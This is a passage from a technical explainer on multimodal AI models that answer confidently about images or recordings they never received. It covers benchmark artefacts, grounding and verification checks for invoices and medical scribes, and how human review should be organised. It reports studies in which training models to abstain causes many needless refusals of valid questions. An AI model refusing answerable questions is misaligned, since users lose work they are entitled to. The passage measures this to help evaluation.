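When the researchers added a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models' mirage rates rose to 90–100%. Mirages were less frequent in the companies' own chat apps than through their programming interfaces, but adding a line to the prompt saying that there was one attachment raised the apps' rate to a similar level.

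GPT-5 judged whether each reply mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty, and replies that did neither counted as mirages. Ahmed and colleagues tested the same judging prompt on the smaller GPT-4o mini against human labels for 420 replies. GPT-4o mini identified 96% of the mirages, but people agreed with only 48% of its mirage verdicts. The 420 replies included answers about wrong images, which the prompt was not designed to judge, so the Stanford rate is probably less inflated than this comparison suggests.

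In a separate experiment, Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose a medical image without providing one. They repeated this 200 times for each of five image types: a skin mole, an electrocardiogram, a brain scan, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide. "Normal" and replies without a diagnosis were among the most common results, but replies naming a disease outnumbered them. Frequent diagnoses included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

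This skew towards disease comes from one model and a leading prompt, which stated that an image was attached and asked for a final diagnosis. A mirage can also be falsely reassuring. In one of the study's examples, GPT-5 reported no acute abnormality on a chest X-ray that did not exist.

### The mirage score

The researchers next measured how much benchmark accuracy survives without images:

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

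One study tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on six image and video benchmarks. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy. The average for each benchmark ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks near the top.

On MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 answered 43.8% of questions correctly without images (456 of 1,042) and 61.5% with them. Its mirage score, the first accuracy divided by the second, is 0.71.

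This ratio overstates how much the text alone helps a model answer, because a model that guesses at random with and without the images has a mirage score of 1. Subtracting the chance level from both accuracies corrects for this. With five options per question, chance is 20%, and the corrected score is (43.8 − 20) / (61.5 − 20), or about 0.57. Some MicroVQA questions have fewer options, so the benchmark's own figure for chance is 22%, which gives a corrected score of about 0.55.

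| Model on MicroVQA | Without images | With images | Mirage score | Corrected for 22% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 0.47 | 0.22 |

Asadi and colleagues claim that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was higher than the extra accuracy gained from images. If so, every mirage score would be above 0.5. But their counts for Gemini 3 Pro contradict this on MicroVQA and on MedXpertQA, a medical benchmark where the model's score comes to 0.49. The counts come from a later part of the study and may reflect separate runs. Either way, they show that models can differ greatly on the same questions, so a buyer should run the ablation on the product it is considering.

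### Patterns hidden in the questions

To test how well a model could score using only the text, the researchers trained a "super-guesser" on ReXVQA, a large benchmark of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. They fine-tuned a text-only Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 of the benchmark's training questions, with the images removed. On the private test set, the super-guesser beat every frontier multimodal model in the comparison and scored more than 10% above the radiologists' average.

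This result shows that a high rank on ReXVQA does not prove that a model can read X-rays. The small model never saw an X-ray, but its training taught it how the benchmark's answers relate to its questions, which the radiologists had no chance to learn. Earlier exposure to the test questions is unlikely to explain the result, because Qwen released the base model about nine months before ReXVQA appeared.

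The wording of the prompt also affected the results. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, GPT-5.1 scored higher with the ordinary prompt in 23 subjects, higher with the guessing prompt in five, and the same with both in two.

Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model uses hidden patterns when it acts as if it had an image, but not when it is openly guessing. That is possible, but the guessing prompt also asked for a written reason, so the two runs differed in more than one way. When removing the image, it is better to keep the normal prompt, because telling the model to guess may lead testers to underestimate how many questions it can answer from the text.

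### What the B-Clean filter removes

B-Clean is the Stanford team's method for repairing an existing benchmark:

1. Run every candidate model on the whole benchmark without images.
2. Remove each question that at least one model answered correctly.
3. Compare the same models on the remaining questions, with images.

An optional step trains a text-only model to find more questions to remove, but the researchers did not use it here. With GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro as candidates, the filter cut MicroVQA by 77%, from 1,042 questions to 240, and removed about three-quarters of MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA.

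The 77% includes questions that models guessed correctly by luck as well as those that the text gives away, because the filter removes both. If three models guess independently among five options, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. At MicroVQA's chance level of 22%, it is about 53%.

A rough correction is possible. Let k be the share of questions that at least one model could work out from the text, and suppose the models guessed at random on the rest:

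0.77 = k + (1 − k) × 0.53

This gives a k of about 0.51. On these assumptions, the models could work out about half the questions without the images, and the filter removed another quarter of the benchmark because of lucky guesses. Half is still a serious problem for a test of vision, but many of the other discarded questions may have been good.

Adding more models makes the problem worse. Ahmed and colleagues applied the same rule to 500 MicroVQA questions with a different set of five models, and it flagged 74% of them. It would have flagged 71% if the models had guessed at random. Open-ended questions mostly avoid the problem because a random answer is rarely right. Across ten benchmarks, at least one of the five models answered 17.5% of the open-ended questions correctly without the image.

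The filter also changes the mix of questions. *MicroVQA* gives the example of a question about the colour of grass. "Green" is a good guess, but the picture is still needed because the grass could be brown. B-Clean would tend to remove the pictures of green grass and keep the brown ones, where the language prior leads to the wrong answer. This may explain why GPT-5.1 scored only 15.4% on the remaining MicroVQA questions, even with the images. Because that score is below chance, it cannot be a fair estimate of the model's general ability to read microscope images.

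Asadi and colleagues say that scores after filtering are relative and apply only to the models used in the filter, and that the filtered benchmarks may still include questions a model could answer without the image. They report that rankings changed on two of the three benchmarks, but the models that swapped places were only one or two percentage points apart after filtering. They say they are not claiming that models never use images or that every high benchmark score is invalid.

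### Two possible causes of mirages

*Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, June 2026) proposes that mirages have two causes. In one, the question contains enough clues for the model to answer from text. In the other, the model forms an internal representation of an image that isn't there and answers as if it were real. Rewriting questions to remove clues would help only with the first cause.

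The researchers compared answers with and without images. They labelled an answer given with the image as mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in very similar words without the image, and as non-mirage if the model said it needed an image when it had none. They also paraphrased each question four times, which let them find pairs with the same image and nearly the same question but different labels.

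They then trained probes, small classifiers that predict the label from a model's internal activations. In the main part of the network, a simple probe trained on these pairs was right 72% to 75% of the time on VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions, where chance is 50%. Its accuracy was 57% to 68% on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA. Probes that used the difference between activations with and without the image reached 96% to 97% on VQA-RAD, but these scores are less impressive than they look because the labels themselves depend on the model's answer without the image.

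VQA-RAD questions contain few clues to their answers. For the smaller of the two models, the correct answer was slightly less likely on average when the prompt was the actual question than when it was just "What is the answer?" On the other two benchmarks, the actual question made the correct answer more likely. Ben-Levi and colleagues take this as a sign that mirages on VQA-RAD come mainly from imagined images.

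The evidence for two separate causes is still weak. A model that gives the same answer with and without an image may have guessed correctly without it and seen the right answer with it. The main results cover only two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B, and no experiment changed the supposed internal image to see whether the answer changed. The researchers describe the two causes as a hypothesis.

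### Newer models and sound

Newer models still answer questions about missing images. Ahmed and colleagues compared several models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and some older ones, on questions without an image. About 61% of the replies gave an answer and did not mention the missing image. The rate was 86% on MicroVQA but 39% on scanned documents, where more replies stated that the page was needed. GPT-5.5 returned nothing in 79% of cases under a tight limit on answer length, so its rate is hard to interpret.

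Audio benchmarks have the same weakness. Foo and colleagues tested eight audio models with and without the recordings. The table shows the models' average accuracy in per cent and the share of it they kept without the recordings, before and after subtracting chance.

| Benchmark | With sound | Without sound | Share kept | Share kept above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU | 68.6 | 44.6 | 65 | 45 |
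| MMAR | 56.5 | 34.2 | 61 | 29 |
| MMAU-Pro (multiple choice) | 50.0 | 36.0 | 72 | 42 |

Answers about speech depended on the recording more than answers about music did. Medical recordings show a similar pattern. *MedMosaic* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 60.5% with the audio and 38.1% without it.

Foo and colleagues also cut each clip into two to five fragments. Only 3% to 4% of the questions that needed sound seemed to need the whole clip, since the model answered the others correctly from at least one fragment. This analysis has the same flaw as B-Clean. With five fragments and four answer options, random guessing would answer a question correctly on at least one fragment 76% of the time.

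### Swapped and edited inputs

Evaluators can remove the input to check whether the test as a whole depends on it, or swap the input to check whether a particular answer follows the evidence. The second check matters more when the usual answer is easy to guess.

*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used pairs of pictures in which an edit changed the number of things to count, such as an animal's legs. A small Qwen model answered 138 of the 197 original pictures correctly. After the edit, it gave the old number in 131 of those 138 cases. Its high score on the originals was therefore very poor evidence that it was counting.

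Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, found the same fault with whole objects. They used an image generator to replace an object with something unrelated, then asked six open models whether the original object was present. The correct answer was always no, but the models answered yes in 27% to 63% of cases. The surrounding scene may have suggested the missing object, and some edits may have been imperfect.

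A test that replaces the entire file is easier to prepare. In the test by Ahmed and colleagues described earlier, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave unsupported answers for 74% of the blank images, 38% of the wrong images of the same kind and 24% of the wrong images from another field. A test that only replaces an invoice with a holiday photograph will therefore be too easy for the model, so it should also use another invoice.

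Many business systems receive text alongside the source, such as a purchase order with an invoice. *Grounding on Request* (2026) describes two useful checks for these systems: the answer should change when the requested source changes, and stay the same when only the competing source does. For example, if a clerk asks for the total on the invoice, the answer should change when that total changes but not when only the purchase order changes.

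### A test in four runs

A buyer can combine these methods by running the same cases four times. Each run should use the same prompt and settings, including any text the system normally receives with the file.

| Run | Invoice | Recorded consultation | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | The page as it normally arrives | The full recording | The correct fields or note |
| Absent | No page, but the usual purchase order | No recording, but the usual patient record | A statement that the file is missing |
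| Swapped | Another supplier's invoice, and a copy with one digit of the total changed | Another patient's recording, and a copy with a different dose | Output that follows the new file, or a warning that it doesn't match |
| Degraded | The total blurred until a person cannot read it | Noise over the words that give the dose | The rest of the output, with that detail marked as unreadable or inaudible |

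The tester scores the swapped run against the new file and separately counts how often the system gives the old answer. Suppose a system gets the total right on 57 of 60 invoices. With the page removed, it still returns the right total for 20, because the purchase order lists the expected amount. The 95% accuracy therefore overstates how well the system reads invoices. The tester then changes the total on all 60 pages, and the system returns the old amount for six. These six errors matter most, because the invoice check is meant to catch invoices that differ from the order.

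A large fall in accuracy without the file shows that the system uses the source for at least some answers, but not necessarily all, so the buyer still needs the swapped run. A small fall means that the answers can be guessed from the text or that the system reads the source badly. If accuracy with the file was high, guessing is the likelier explanation, and the tester should choose details that nobody could guess, such as account numbers.

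Results from the degraded run are harder to interpret, because a correct answer counts against the system only if the damage has hidden the detail the answer reports. Lan and colleagues deleted 75% of the visual tokens that Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B normally receive, and accuracy on POPE fell by only about three points. With no image, accuracy fell to nearly chance, so the models were using the pictures. A few of the remaining tokens may be enough to recognise a bus, especially since the encoder has already mixed information between patches.

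The degraded run also tests abstention. Lan and colleagues added "unknown" as an answer option and mixed heavy noise into the images. Gemma 3 12B chose "unknown" for 78% of the noisy images but never when the image was missing. A system that handles blurred pages well can therefore still fail when a file is missing, so the tester has to check both.

For audio, the tester should run the model once without the recording and once with silence in its place. Foo and colleagues warn that silence is itself an input and can affect the answer. *Long Listening Thoughts* (2026) reports that a model did worse with noise than with no audio, and interprets this as a sign that the model was listening. The noise could also have distracted the model, so this result alone doesn't show that the model understands speech.

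Tests of speech input benefit from an extra run that uses an accurate transcript instead of the recording. *GlobeAudio* (2026) compares results with audio, with a transcript and with neither. If an AI scribe omits a dose when given the recording but includes it when given the transcript, the fault is probably in the speech recognition. If it omits the dose both times, the vendor should look at the step that writes the note.

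## Tying each statement to a place in the source

Tests on prepared files can be used to estimate how often a system invents something, but not to identify which new invoices will contain an invention. A clerk has to find those by comparing the output with the page, and grounding makes this quicker by showing the line each value came from.

Grounding works best within a series of checks. The table lists them in the order in which they run.

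| Step | Catches | Costs | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Check that the file arrived and is legible; in a recording, find the speech | Missing, blank and silent files | Very little computing, but it may reject faint pages or quiet speech | A clear photograph of the wrong invoice |
| 2. Ask for named fields, and allow "not present" and "unreadable" | Values invented for blank or hidden fields | Needless refusals | Guesses that the model makes anyway |
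| 3. Require a region, a quoted line or a time stamp for each value | Values with no source, or from the wrong line | Longer output and some preparation of each document | A wrong reading of the right place |
| 4. Check that evidence with a separate reader or detector | Misread digits, invented objects | Another model run, and some new errors | Errors that both readers make |
| 5. Apply rules | Sums that don't add up, impossible dates, unknown codes | Work to write and update the rules | Wrong values that look plausible |
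| 6. Look up general knowledge in a reference | Facts that the model recalled wrongly | Access to a current reference | Gaps and errors in the reference |
| 7. Abstain if a check fails | Nothing new, but it stops a suspect value from going further | Somebody's time | Every error that passed the checks |

### Checking the file and finding the speech

Ordinary software can confirm that an upload succeeded, that the image is not a single colour, and that it has enough pixels to show small print. These simple checks catch blank images, for which Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave unsupported answers about three-quarters of the time, but they would not catch a sharp photograph of another customer's invoice.

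A more ambitious check uses a second model to judge whether the image suits the question. Ahmed and colleagues added such a check before Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using SigLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. Unsupported answers about blank and wrong images fell from about 45% to 6%, but the system with the check declined 26% of the questions that had the right image. For invoices, comparing the supplier's name or order number on the page with the upload record is probably better.

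For recordings, the first check is to find where anyone speaks. Barański and colleagues tested this check on more of their speech clips with added noise. The table shows the percentage of transcripts that contain loops or known stock phrases, and the word error rate (WER), which can exceed 100% because extra words count as errors.

| Treatment | Loops or stock phrases | WER |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3 | 104.8 |
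| Whisper's own setting for skipping long silences | 14.6 | 39.8 |
| WebRTC speech detector before Whisper | 12.5 | 68.3 |
| Silero speech detector before Whisper | 0.2 | 8.0 |
| Deleting loops and stock phrases afterwards | 0.0 | 17.1 |
| Silero before, deletion afterwards | 0.0 | 6.5 |

The zeros in the middle column mean little, because the last two treatments delete exactly what the column counts. The researchers also left everyday phrases off their list, including "thank you", which made up a quarter of Whisper's hallucinations on recordings without speech. The fall in WER from 105% to 8% is better evidence that Silero works. The other detector did far worse, so a buyer should ask which one a product uses. The gain in a real consultation may be smaller, because the test used clear recordings with up to half a minute of noise added.

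A speech detector can also remove a patient's quiet "yes". *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* recommends keeping uncertain segments and flagging them for another transcription or a human check. The software must also record what it cut. Barański and colleagues joined the detected speech into one shorter file, and a time stamp in such a file gives the wrong moment in the original unless the software converts it.

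The detector is also useful after transcription. A transcription service could check every recording for runs of six or more repeated tokens and for words written where Silero had found no speech, the two signs Zolkepli used to find invented text.

### Asking for fields that may be empty

Asking for named fields, such as the supplier, net amount, tax and total, gives the software something definite to check. Each field should accept "not present" and "unreadable" as separate answers, because a new photograph may fix an unreadable field but not a missing one. Fields filled in by an AI scribe should also accept "not discussed". Without that option, a template with a heading for examination findings can lead the scribe to write a sentence like the "no masses found" that some of the Ontario scribes invented.

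A model that is allowed to give these answers may not use them well. When Ahmed and colleagues instructed Qwen2.5-VL-7B to abstain if the image did not support the question, unsupported answers about blank and wrong images fell to 7%, but the model also declined to answer 38% of the valid questions. When they made it classify the image as suitable or unsuitable before answering, unsupported answers fell to 0.8%, but it declined 71% of the valid questions.

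Larger models may handle such instructions better, but the current models that misread South African maternity records never flagged their uncertainty. A tester therefore has to count both invented values and needless refusals for the product being tested.

### Regions, quotations and time stamps

A value taken from a page can be tied to a region, given as a page number and the corners of a box, or to a quoted line such as "Total due £1,386.00". A statement taken from a recording is tied to a start and end time. If a note reads "Blood test ordered" and gives a time stamp, the doctor can replay eight seconds, hear "We could do a blood test if it hasn't settled", and see that the test was only suggested.

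Models often give the right answer but cite the wrong place in the source. *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,897 questions about 711 PDF documents averaging 41 pages. Each model had to return an answer and a box around every paragraph, table or figure that supported it. The researchers identified the essential evidence by covering one element at a time and checking whether a strong model could still answer.

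An answer passed the strict test if a judge model scored it at least 4 out of 5 and its evidence also passed. The evidence passed if the judge scored its relevance at least 4 out of 5, or if the boxes matched at least 60% of the essential elements. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | Average answer mark, scaled to 100 | Answers that passed the strict test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.1 | 76.0 |
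| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 17.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72.3 | 22.5 |

The first three models answered about equally well but differed greatly in the evidence they gave. The first column averages marks and the second counts passes, so the gap between them is not the exact share of right answers with wrong evidence. Choosing the wrong page or the wrong element accounts for 35% to 52% of the failures, and badly drawn boxes account for only 1% to 5%. The test dates from May 2026, and the makers of the leading models have since released newer ones.

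Part of the problem is the format. Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026), in *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels*, compared boxes with quotations on 719 of the CiteVQA questions, using six open models. Their method has three steps:

1. A layout program divides every page into blocks, such as paragraphs and tables.
2. The model answers the question and copies out the words that support its answer.
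3. Another model compares each quotation with pictures of the blocks and assigns it to the most similar one.

When the models had to write coordinates, they found at most 8% of the essential evidence. When they wrote quotations instead, they found 26% to 47%. The share of correct answers with inadequate evidence fell from 82–97% to 39–65%, which is still too high for an audit. Preparing a document takes about half a minute on a graphics processor, and each question then adds almost no time. The method may work less well on poor scans, since most of the test documents contained usable digital text.

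Liu and colleagues also trained one small model to cite better evidence. It found 51% of the essential elements instead of 40%, mainly by citing 4.6 regions per answer instead of 2.1, which gives a reviewer more than twice as many regions to check.

#### Evidence added after the answer

A region can look convincing even if the model never used it. In one control experiment, Liu and colleagues searched the document using only the question and the model's answer, without the quotations. This search found 33% to 43% of the essential evidence, about as much as the quotations did. A system could therefore guess an answer first and find a suitable region later. The quotation method also always returns a block, even when the model invented the quotation.

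Software can catch an invented quotation by searching for the exact words in a separate transcription of the region. To find out whether the answer depended on the region, a tester can cover it and run the question again. De Grandis, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *DocAttriBench*, used this idea to label evidence for about 296,000 questions. They measured

Δ = log(perplexity with the region covered) − log(perplexity with the full page)

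Perplexity measures how improbable the answer is under the model, averaged over its tokens. If the typical token of "£1,386.00" has a probability of 0.9 with the total visible and 0.3 with it covered, Δ is the natural logarithm of 0.9/0.3, or 1.1. If the probability stays at 0.9 when the total is covered, Δ is zero and the figure probably came from somewhere else, perhaps a purchase order in the prompt.

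Buyers of commercial models often can't see these probabilities, but they can compare the answers the system gives with the total visible and with it covered. When the total is covered, the system should return "not present" or "unreadable". An unchanged answer is a warning unless the total appears twice on the page, in which case the tester has to cover both copies. Because this check requires extra runs, it is more suitable for a test set than for every invoice.

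### Rereading the evidence

A model can mark the correct region and still misread the text inside it. If the page shows £1,386.00 and the model returns £1,886.00 with a perfect box around the total, the output passes every test of location. To catch this error, a second reader has to transcribe the boxed area without knowing the first answer. Cropping the image to that area also makes each digit fill more of it, so the encoder loses less detail. The crop should include the words next to the figure, since a second reader that receives only "£1,205.00" can't tell that this is the net amount.

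For objects in photographs, a detector can provide the second check. Given a word such as "handbag", it returns boxes with scores. A single high score is weak evidence because a patch of background can resemble many things. In *Semantic-Spatial Agreement Verification for Mitigating Object Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Ren, Gao and colleagues (2026) therefore query the detector with four phrasings for each object, such as "handbag" and "a photo of handbag". If the object is there, all four queries should return boxes in the same place.

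Their method, SSAV, combines two numbers. The first, S₁, is the average of the best score from each query. The second is S₂ = ρ × u × d:

- ρ is the share of the four best boxes that belong to the largest overlapping group.
- u is the average overlap within that group, or 0.25 if the group has only one box.
- d is higher when the best box clearly beats the second-best one for the same query.

The final score is √(S₁ × S₂). Suppose S₁ is 0.4 and d is 0.6. If all four boxes overlap by 80%, S₂ is 1 × 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.48, and the final score is 0.44. If the boxes are scattered, S₂ is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.6, or about 0.04, and the final score is 0.12. If an object scores below a set threshold, the software deletes it from the caption.

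On 500 photographs, SSAV reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions that named an absent object from 49.4% to 32.8%. Deleting the same number of objects at random reduced it to 43.4%, so more than a third of the improvement came from naming fewer objects. Two other models improved by similar proportions. The check added 16% to the running time.

The method also deleted real objects. It rejected 464 of the 1,569 objects that LLaVA named, but only 373 were clearly absent and another 38 were ambiguous. At least 53 of the deletions must therefore have removed something in the picture. On one set of difficult yes-or-no questions, the best setting corrected 240 wrong answers but made 109 right answers wrong. On easier questions about randomly chosen objects, LLaVA's accuracy fell from 90.3% to 88.5%.

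Ren and colleagues tested only models from 2023, which describe nonexistent objects often enough for a modest detector to help. With a better model, the same detector might make more answers wrong than it corrects. It also can't check whether the kettle is white or read its label.

### Errors that two readers share

A second reader helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a test of 15 models. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

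More accurate models also tend to share more errors, according to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). In one case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between the two. Using models from different companies therefore doesn't guarantee independent answers.

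But some pairs of models share far fewer errors than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) took the cases in which at least one model in a pair was wrong and measured how often both gave the same wrong answer. Among four pairs, the share ranged from 2% to 47%.

These results come mostly from multiple-choice questions in text, where two models can easily give the same wrong answer by chance. If a question has four options and both models pick a wrong one at random, they will match a third of the time. Two random misreadings of an invoice total would rarely match, but misreadings aren't random when the same glare covers the page and both models are biased toward the same kind of number.

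To detect shared errors, evaluators can take labelled files that the first reader gets wrong and count how often the second gives the same wrong value. Suppose each reader gets 5% of totals wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 0.25% of invoices. If the second repeats half of the first one's errors, both give the same wrong total on 2.5% of invoices, ten times as many.

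Traditional OCR software is a sensible addition to a multimodal model because it relies less on which words are likely to appear. Where the print is unclear, a second photograph will probably help more than a second model because it may show digits that are unreadable in the first.

### Rules and reference works

Many values on a page constrain one another, so rules can check them. The net amount plus tax should equal the total, the due date should not precede the invoice date, and a currency code should be on the official list. International bank account numbers contain check digits that expose any single misread digit. Invoice totals have no check digits, so checking them depends on the sum.

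Rules miss wrong values that satisfy them. A list of approved medicines would not have caught the scribe's swap of dutasteride for solifenacin, because both combinations are real products. Rules also raise false alarms when the source contains the mistake. If a supplier adds up an invoice incorrectly, even a perfect transcription will fail the check on the total.

A rule should flag a value and never replace it. If software changes a supplier's total to make the sum work, it creates a figure that is not on the page and erases the supplier's error from the record.

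A reference work should supply knowledge that isn't in the source, such as the butterfly's genus in the FACTS question. The model reports what is visible, the system looks up the rest in a catalogue, and each part of the answer is marked as visible or looked up. The transcription of the museum label keeps the misprinted date, 1067, and a separate note gives the correct one, 1066.

### Training a model to decline

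If any check fails, the software should withhold the value, however confident the model's wording is. A model can also learn to decline by itself, which would help when no other check applies. Ahmed and colleagues developed a training method for this called TIDE, based on their argument that ordinary training never penalises answers about missing images. It has two stages:

1. They train the layer that connects the encoder to the decoder to match each question with its own image rather than with other images.
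2. They train the decoder on 3,000 questions, each in four versions: with the right image, a blank one, a wrong one of the same kind, and a wrong one from another field. The target is the correct answer for the first version and a refusal for the other three.

They ran the method 15 times on ten open models and tested each result on 1,000 new questions, again in four versions. The models gave unsupported answers to between 45% and 88% of the questions with blank or wrong images before training, and to between 3% and 18% afterwards. The table shows the average percentages from four runs on Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

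| Image and response | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Blank image, unsupported answer | 73.9 | 0.4 |
| Wrong image from another field, unsupported answer | 23.7 | 3.5 |
| Wrong image of the same kind, unsupported answer | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Right image, refusal | 2.6 | 14.8 |

The method nearly eliminated answers about blank images, but many answers about wrong images of the same kind remained. These are the hardest to spot in an office that handles many invoices. The method also worked on MMStar, a benchmark not used in training, where unsupported answers fell from 38% to 5% with almost no change in accuracy.

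The main drawback is that the models refuse questions they should answer. The rate of these needless refusals ranged from 3.5% to 25% across the four Qwen runs, which differed only in their random starting point. In one run on another model, InternVL3-8B, it was 44%. The runs with the fewest inventions generally had the most refusals. A developer can adjust the balance afterwards by making the first word of a refusal less likely. In one run, this cut needless refusals from 29% to 10%, and the rate of unsupported answers was 10%.

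Further experiments suggest that most of the improvement comes from training on the wrong and blank images. Training on refusals to unanswerable questions about the right image left the rate of unsupported answers at 77%. Adding only blank images taught the model little beyond recognising blank images. The value of the first stage is less clear, since running it before the second made little difference to the result.

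Whether the training is worthwhile depends on how often bad files arrive. Suppose 10 of 1,000 files are bad, with the same mix of blank and wrong files as in the test. At the average rates for Qwen, training would prevent three or four unsupported answers and cause about 120 extra refusals. Some of those refusals would replace wrong answers, because the original model got only 47% of the valid questions right. Still, a clerk who gets that many needless refusals may stop taking them seriously. The simple file check in the first step would catch the blank images with very little work.

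### The invoice, step by step

Take the glare-damaged invoice again, with its net amount of £1,205.00 and a total that reads £1,??6.00. Suppose the model returns £1,386.00.

1. The file has arrived and most of the page is sharp, so it passes.
2. The total field allows "unreadable", but the model guesses anyway.
3. The model draws a correct box around the total, so the evidence passes too.
4. A second reader receives the crop and returns "£1,??6.00". The readings differ, which is enough to stop the value. If the second reader also guesses £1,386.00, the error continues.
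5. The sum can't run because the tax is hidden. But a total of £1,386.00 implies tax of £181.00, or 15%, and the standard rate in the United Kingdom is 20%. A rule about tax rates would flag this.
6. The purchase order gives £1,446.00, which doesn't match.
7. The system abstains. It reports the legible digits and asks for a new photograph.

A guess of £1,446.00 would be much harder to catch. It implies tax at exactly 20% and matches the purchase order, and a second model might reach the same figure by the same reasoning. If the glare also hides a delivery charge of £25 plus tax, the printed total is £1,476.00, and the customer underpays by £30. All three checks can miss this error because they depend on the supplier having charged only for the goods on the order.

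The next table follows 10,000 invoices. Without any checks, the model would return wrong totals for 500 of them. All the rates are invented for illustration. The second column gives each step's catch rate when tested alone on all 500 errors, and the third shows how many errors would be left if the steps were independent. The fourth gives each step's catch rate on the errors that actually reach it.

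| Step | Catch rate alone | Left if independent | Catch rate in sequence | Actually left | Correct totals stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File check | 20% | 400 | 20% | 400 | 100 |
| Named fields | 25% | 300 | 20% | 320 | 100 |
| Evidence required | 20% | 240 | 10% | 288 | 150 |
| Second reader | 60% | 96 | 50% | 144 | 250 |
| Rules | 60% | 38 | 40% | 86 | 150 |
| Supplier and order records | 50% | 19 | 25% | 65 | 250 |

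The seventh step, abstention, withholds 435 wrong totals and 1,000 correct ones, all of which need human review or a new photograph. The system accepts the other 8,565, of which 65 are wrong. Multiplying the separate catch rates gives an estimate of 19 wrong totals, less than a third of the true number.

The gap arises because the early steps remove the easy errors. Suppose half the errors are easy and half are hard, and that two checks each catch 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. Each check catches 60% overall, so multiplying their miss rates gives an estimate of 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, getting past both. The actual figure is 25%, because 1% of the easy errors and 49% of the hard ones get past both checks.

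A tester can avoid this mistake by running every check on every known error and counting the errors that no check catches. This takes many known errors. Even if the checks catch all of 60 known errors, up to 5% of such errors could still get through, by the rule of three.

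## Organising human review so that it catches errors

In the invoice example, the software withheld 1,435 of 10,000 invoices and accepted the rest, including 65 with wrong totals. A clerk who reviews only the withheld invoices can't find those 65, however carefully she works. An organisation therefore has to choose which outputs people see, as well as how they check them.

### Choosing what people review

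Suppose an AI scribe writes 10,000 notes, and 300 of them contain one serious invention each, such as a treatment that nobody mentioned. The table compares four ways of choosing notes for review, assuming reviewers catch 70% of the inventions in the notes they read. The numbers of inventions in the second and third rows are guesses, which a clinic would have to replace with its own measurements.

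| Notes reviewed | Number of notes | Inventions among them | Found | Left in the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 300 | 210 | 90 |
| The fifth with the lowest model confidence | 2,000 | 100 | 70 | 230 |
| Those that start, stop or change a treatment | 4,000 | 240 | 168 | 132 |
| A random tenth | 1,000 | 30 | 21 | 279 |

Reviewing everything leaves the fewest errors if the reviewers can keep up. *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* reports that senior radiologists in large Chinese hospitals review more than 100 reports a day on average. Even if they spent an entire eight-hour day on review, they would have less than five minutes per report. If rushed reviewers caught only 40% of inventions, reviewing all 10,000 notes would leave 180. If they took more time, reviewed only the 4,000 treatment notes and caught 85% of the inventions in them, 96 would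 remain across all 10,000 notes.

Choosing which notes to review by their consequences focuses reviewers on the notes where a mistake would do most harm. This works well for invented details, because an invented treatment is itself a reason to select the note, but badly for omissions. If the scribe leaves out a penicillin allergy, the note may look routine and nobody will select it.

Software can easily apply a confidence threshold to every output. The confidence usually comes from the probabilities the model gave its own words, so it measures how predictable the text was to the model. An unusual surname can get a low probability even when the model read it correctly. A speech model can invent "thanks for watching" after a silent stretch and give it a high probability, because once it has written "thanks for", its language prior makes the next word almost certain. The threshold then sends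 the correct surname to a reviewer but not the invented phrase.

Thresholds are still useful for blurred characters and other misreadings where the model's confidence is low. A tester can measure how useful by running the system on files with known errors and counting how many of those errors fall below the threshold. If only a third do, as in the table, even a reviewer who catches every error below the threshold would leave 200 of the 300 inventions uncorrected.

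A random sample removes few errors, but it shows how many the other methods miss. It should therefore run alongside them.

### How many errors remain

For outputs that people review, the arithmetic is:

remaining errors = errors produced × (1 − catch rate)

If a scribe produces 300 serious inventions and reviewers catch 70% of them, 90 remain. A better scribe that produces half as many would leave 45 at the same catch rate. Raising the catch rate to 85% would also leave 45 of the original 300, because reviewers would miss 15% instead of 30%.

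Reviewers who rarely find anything wrong may read less carefully, so a better scribe can lower the catch rate. If reviewers caught 60% of the better scribe's 150 inventions instead of 70%, 60 would remain instead of 45.

Counting corrections doesn't show how many errors are left. If a clinic's doctors removed 210 invented statements, they missed 90 if their detection rate was 70%, or 210 if it was 50%.

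### Automation bias in image reading

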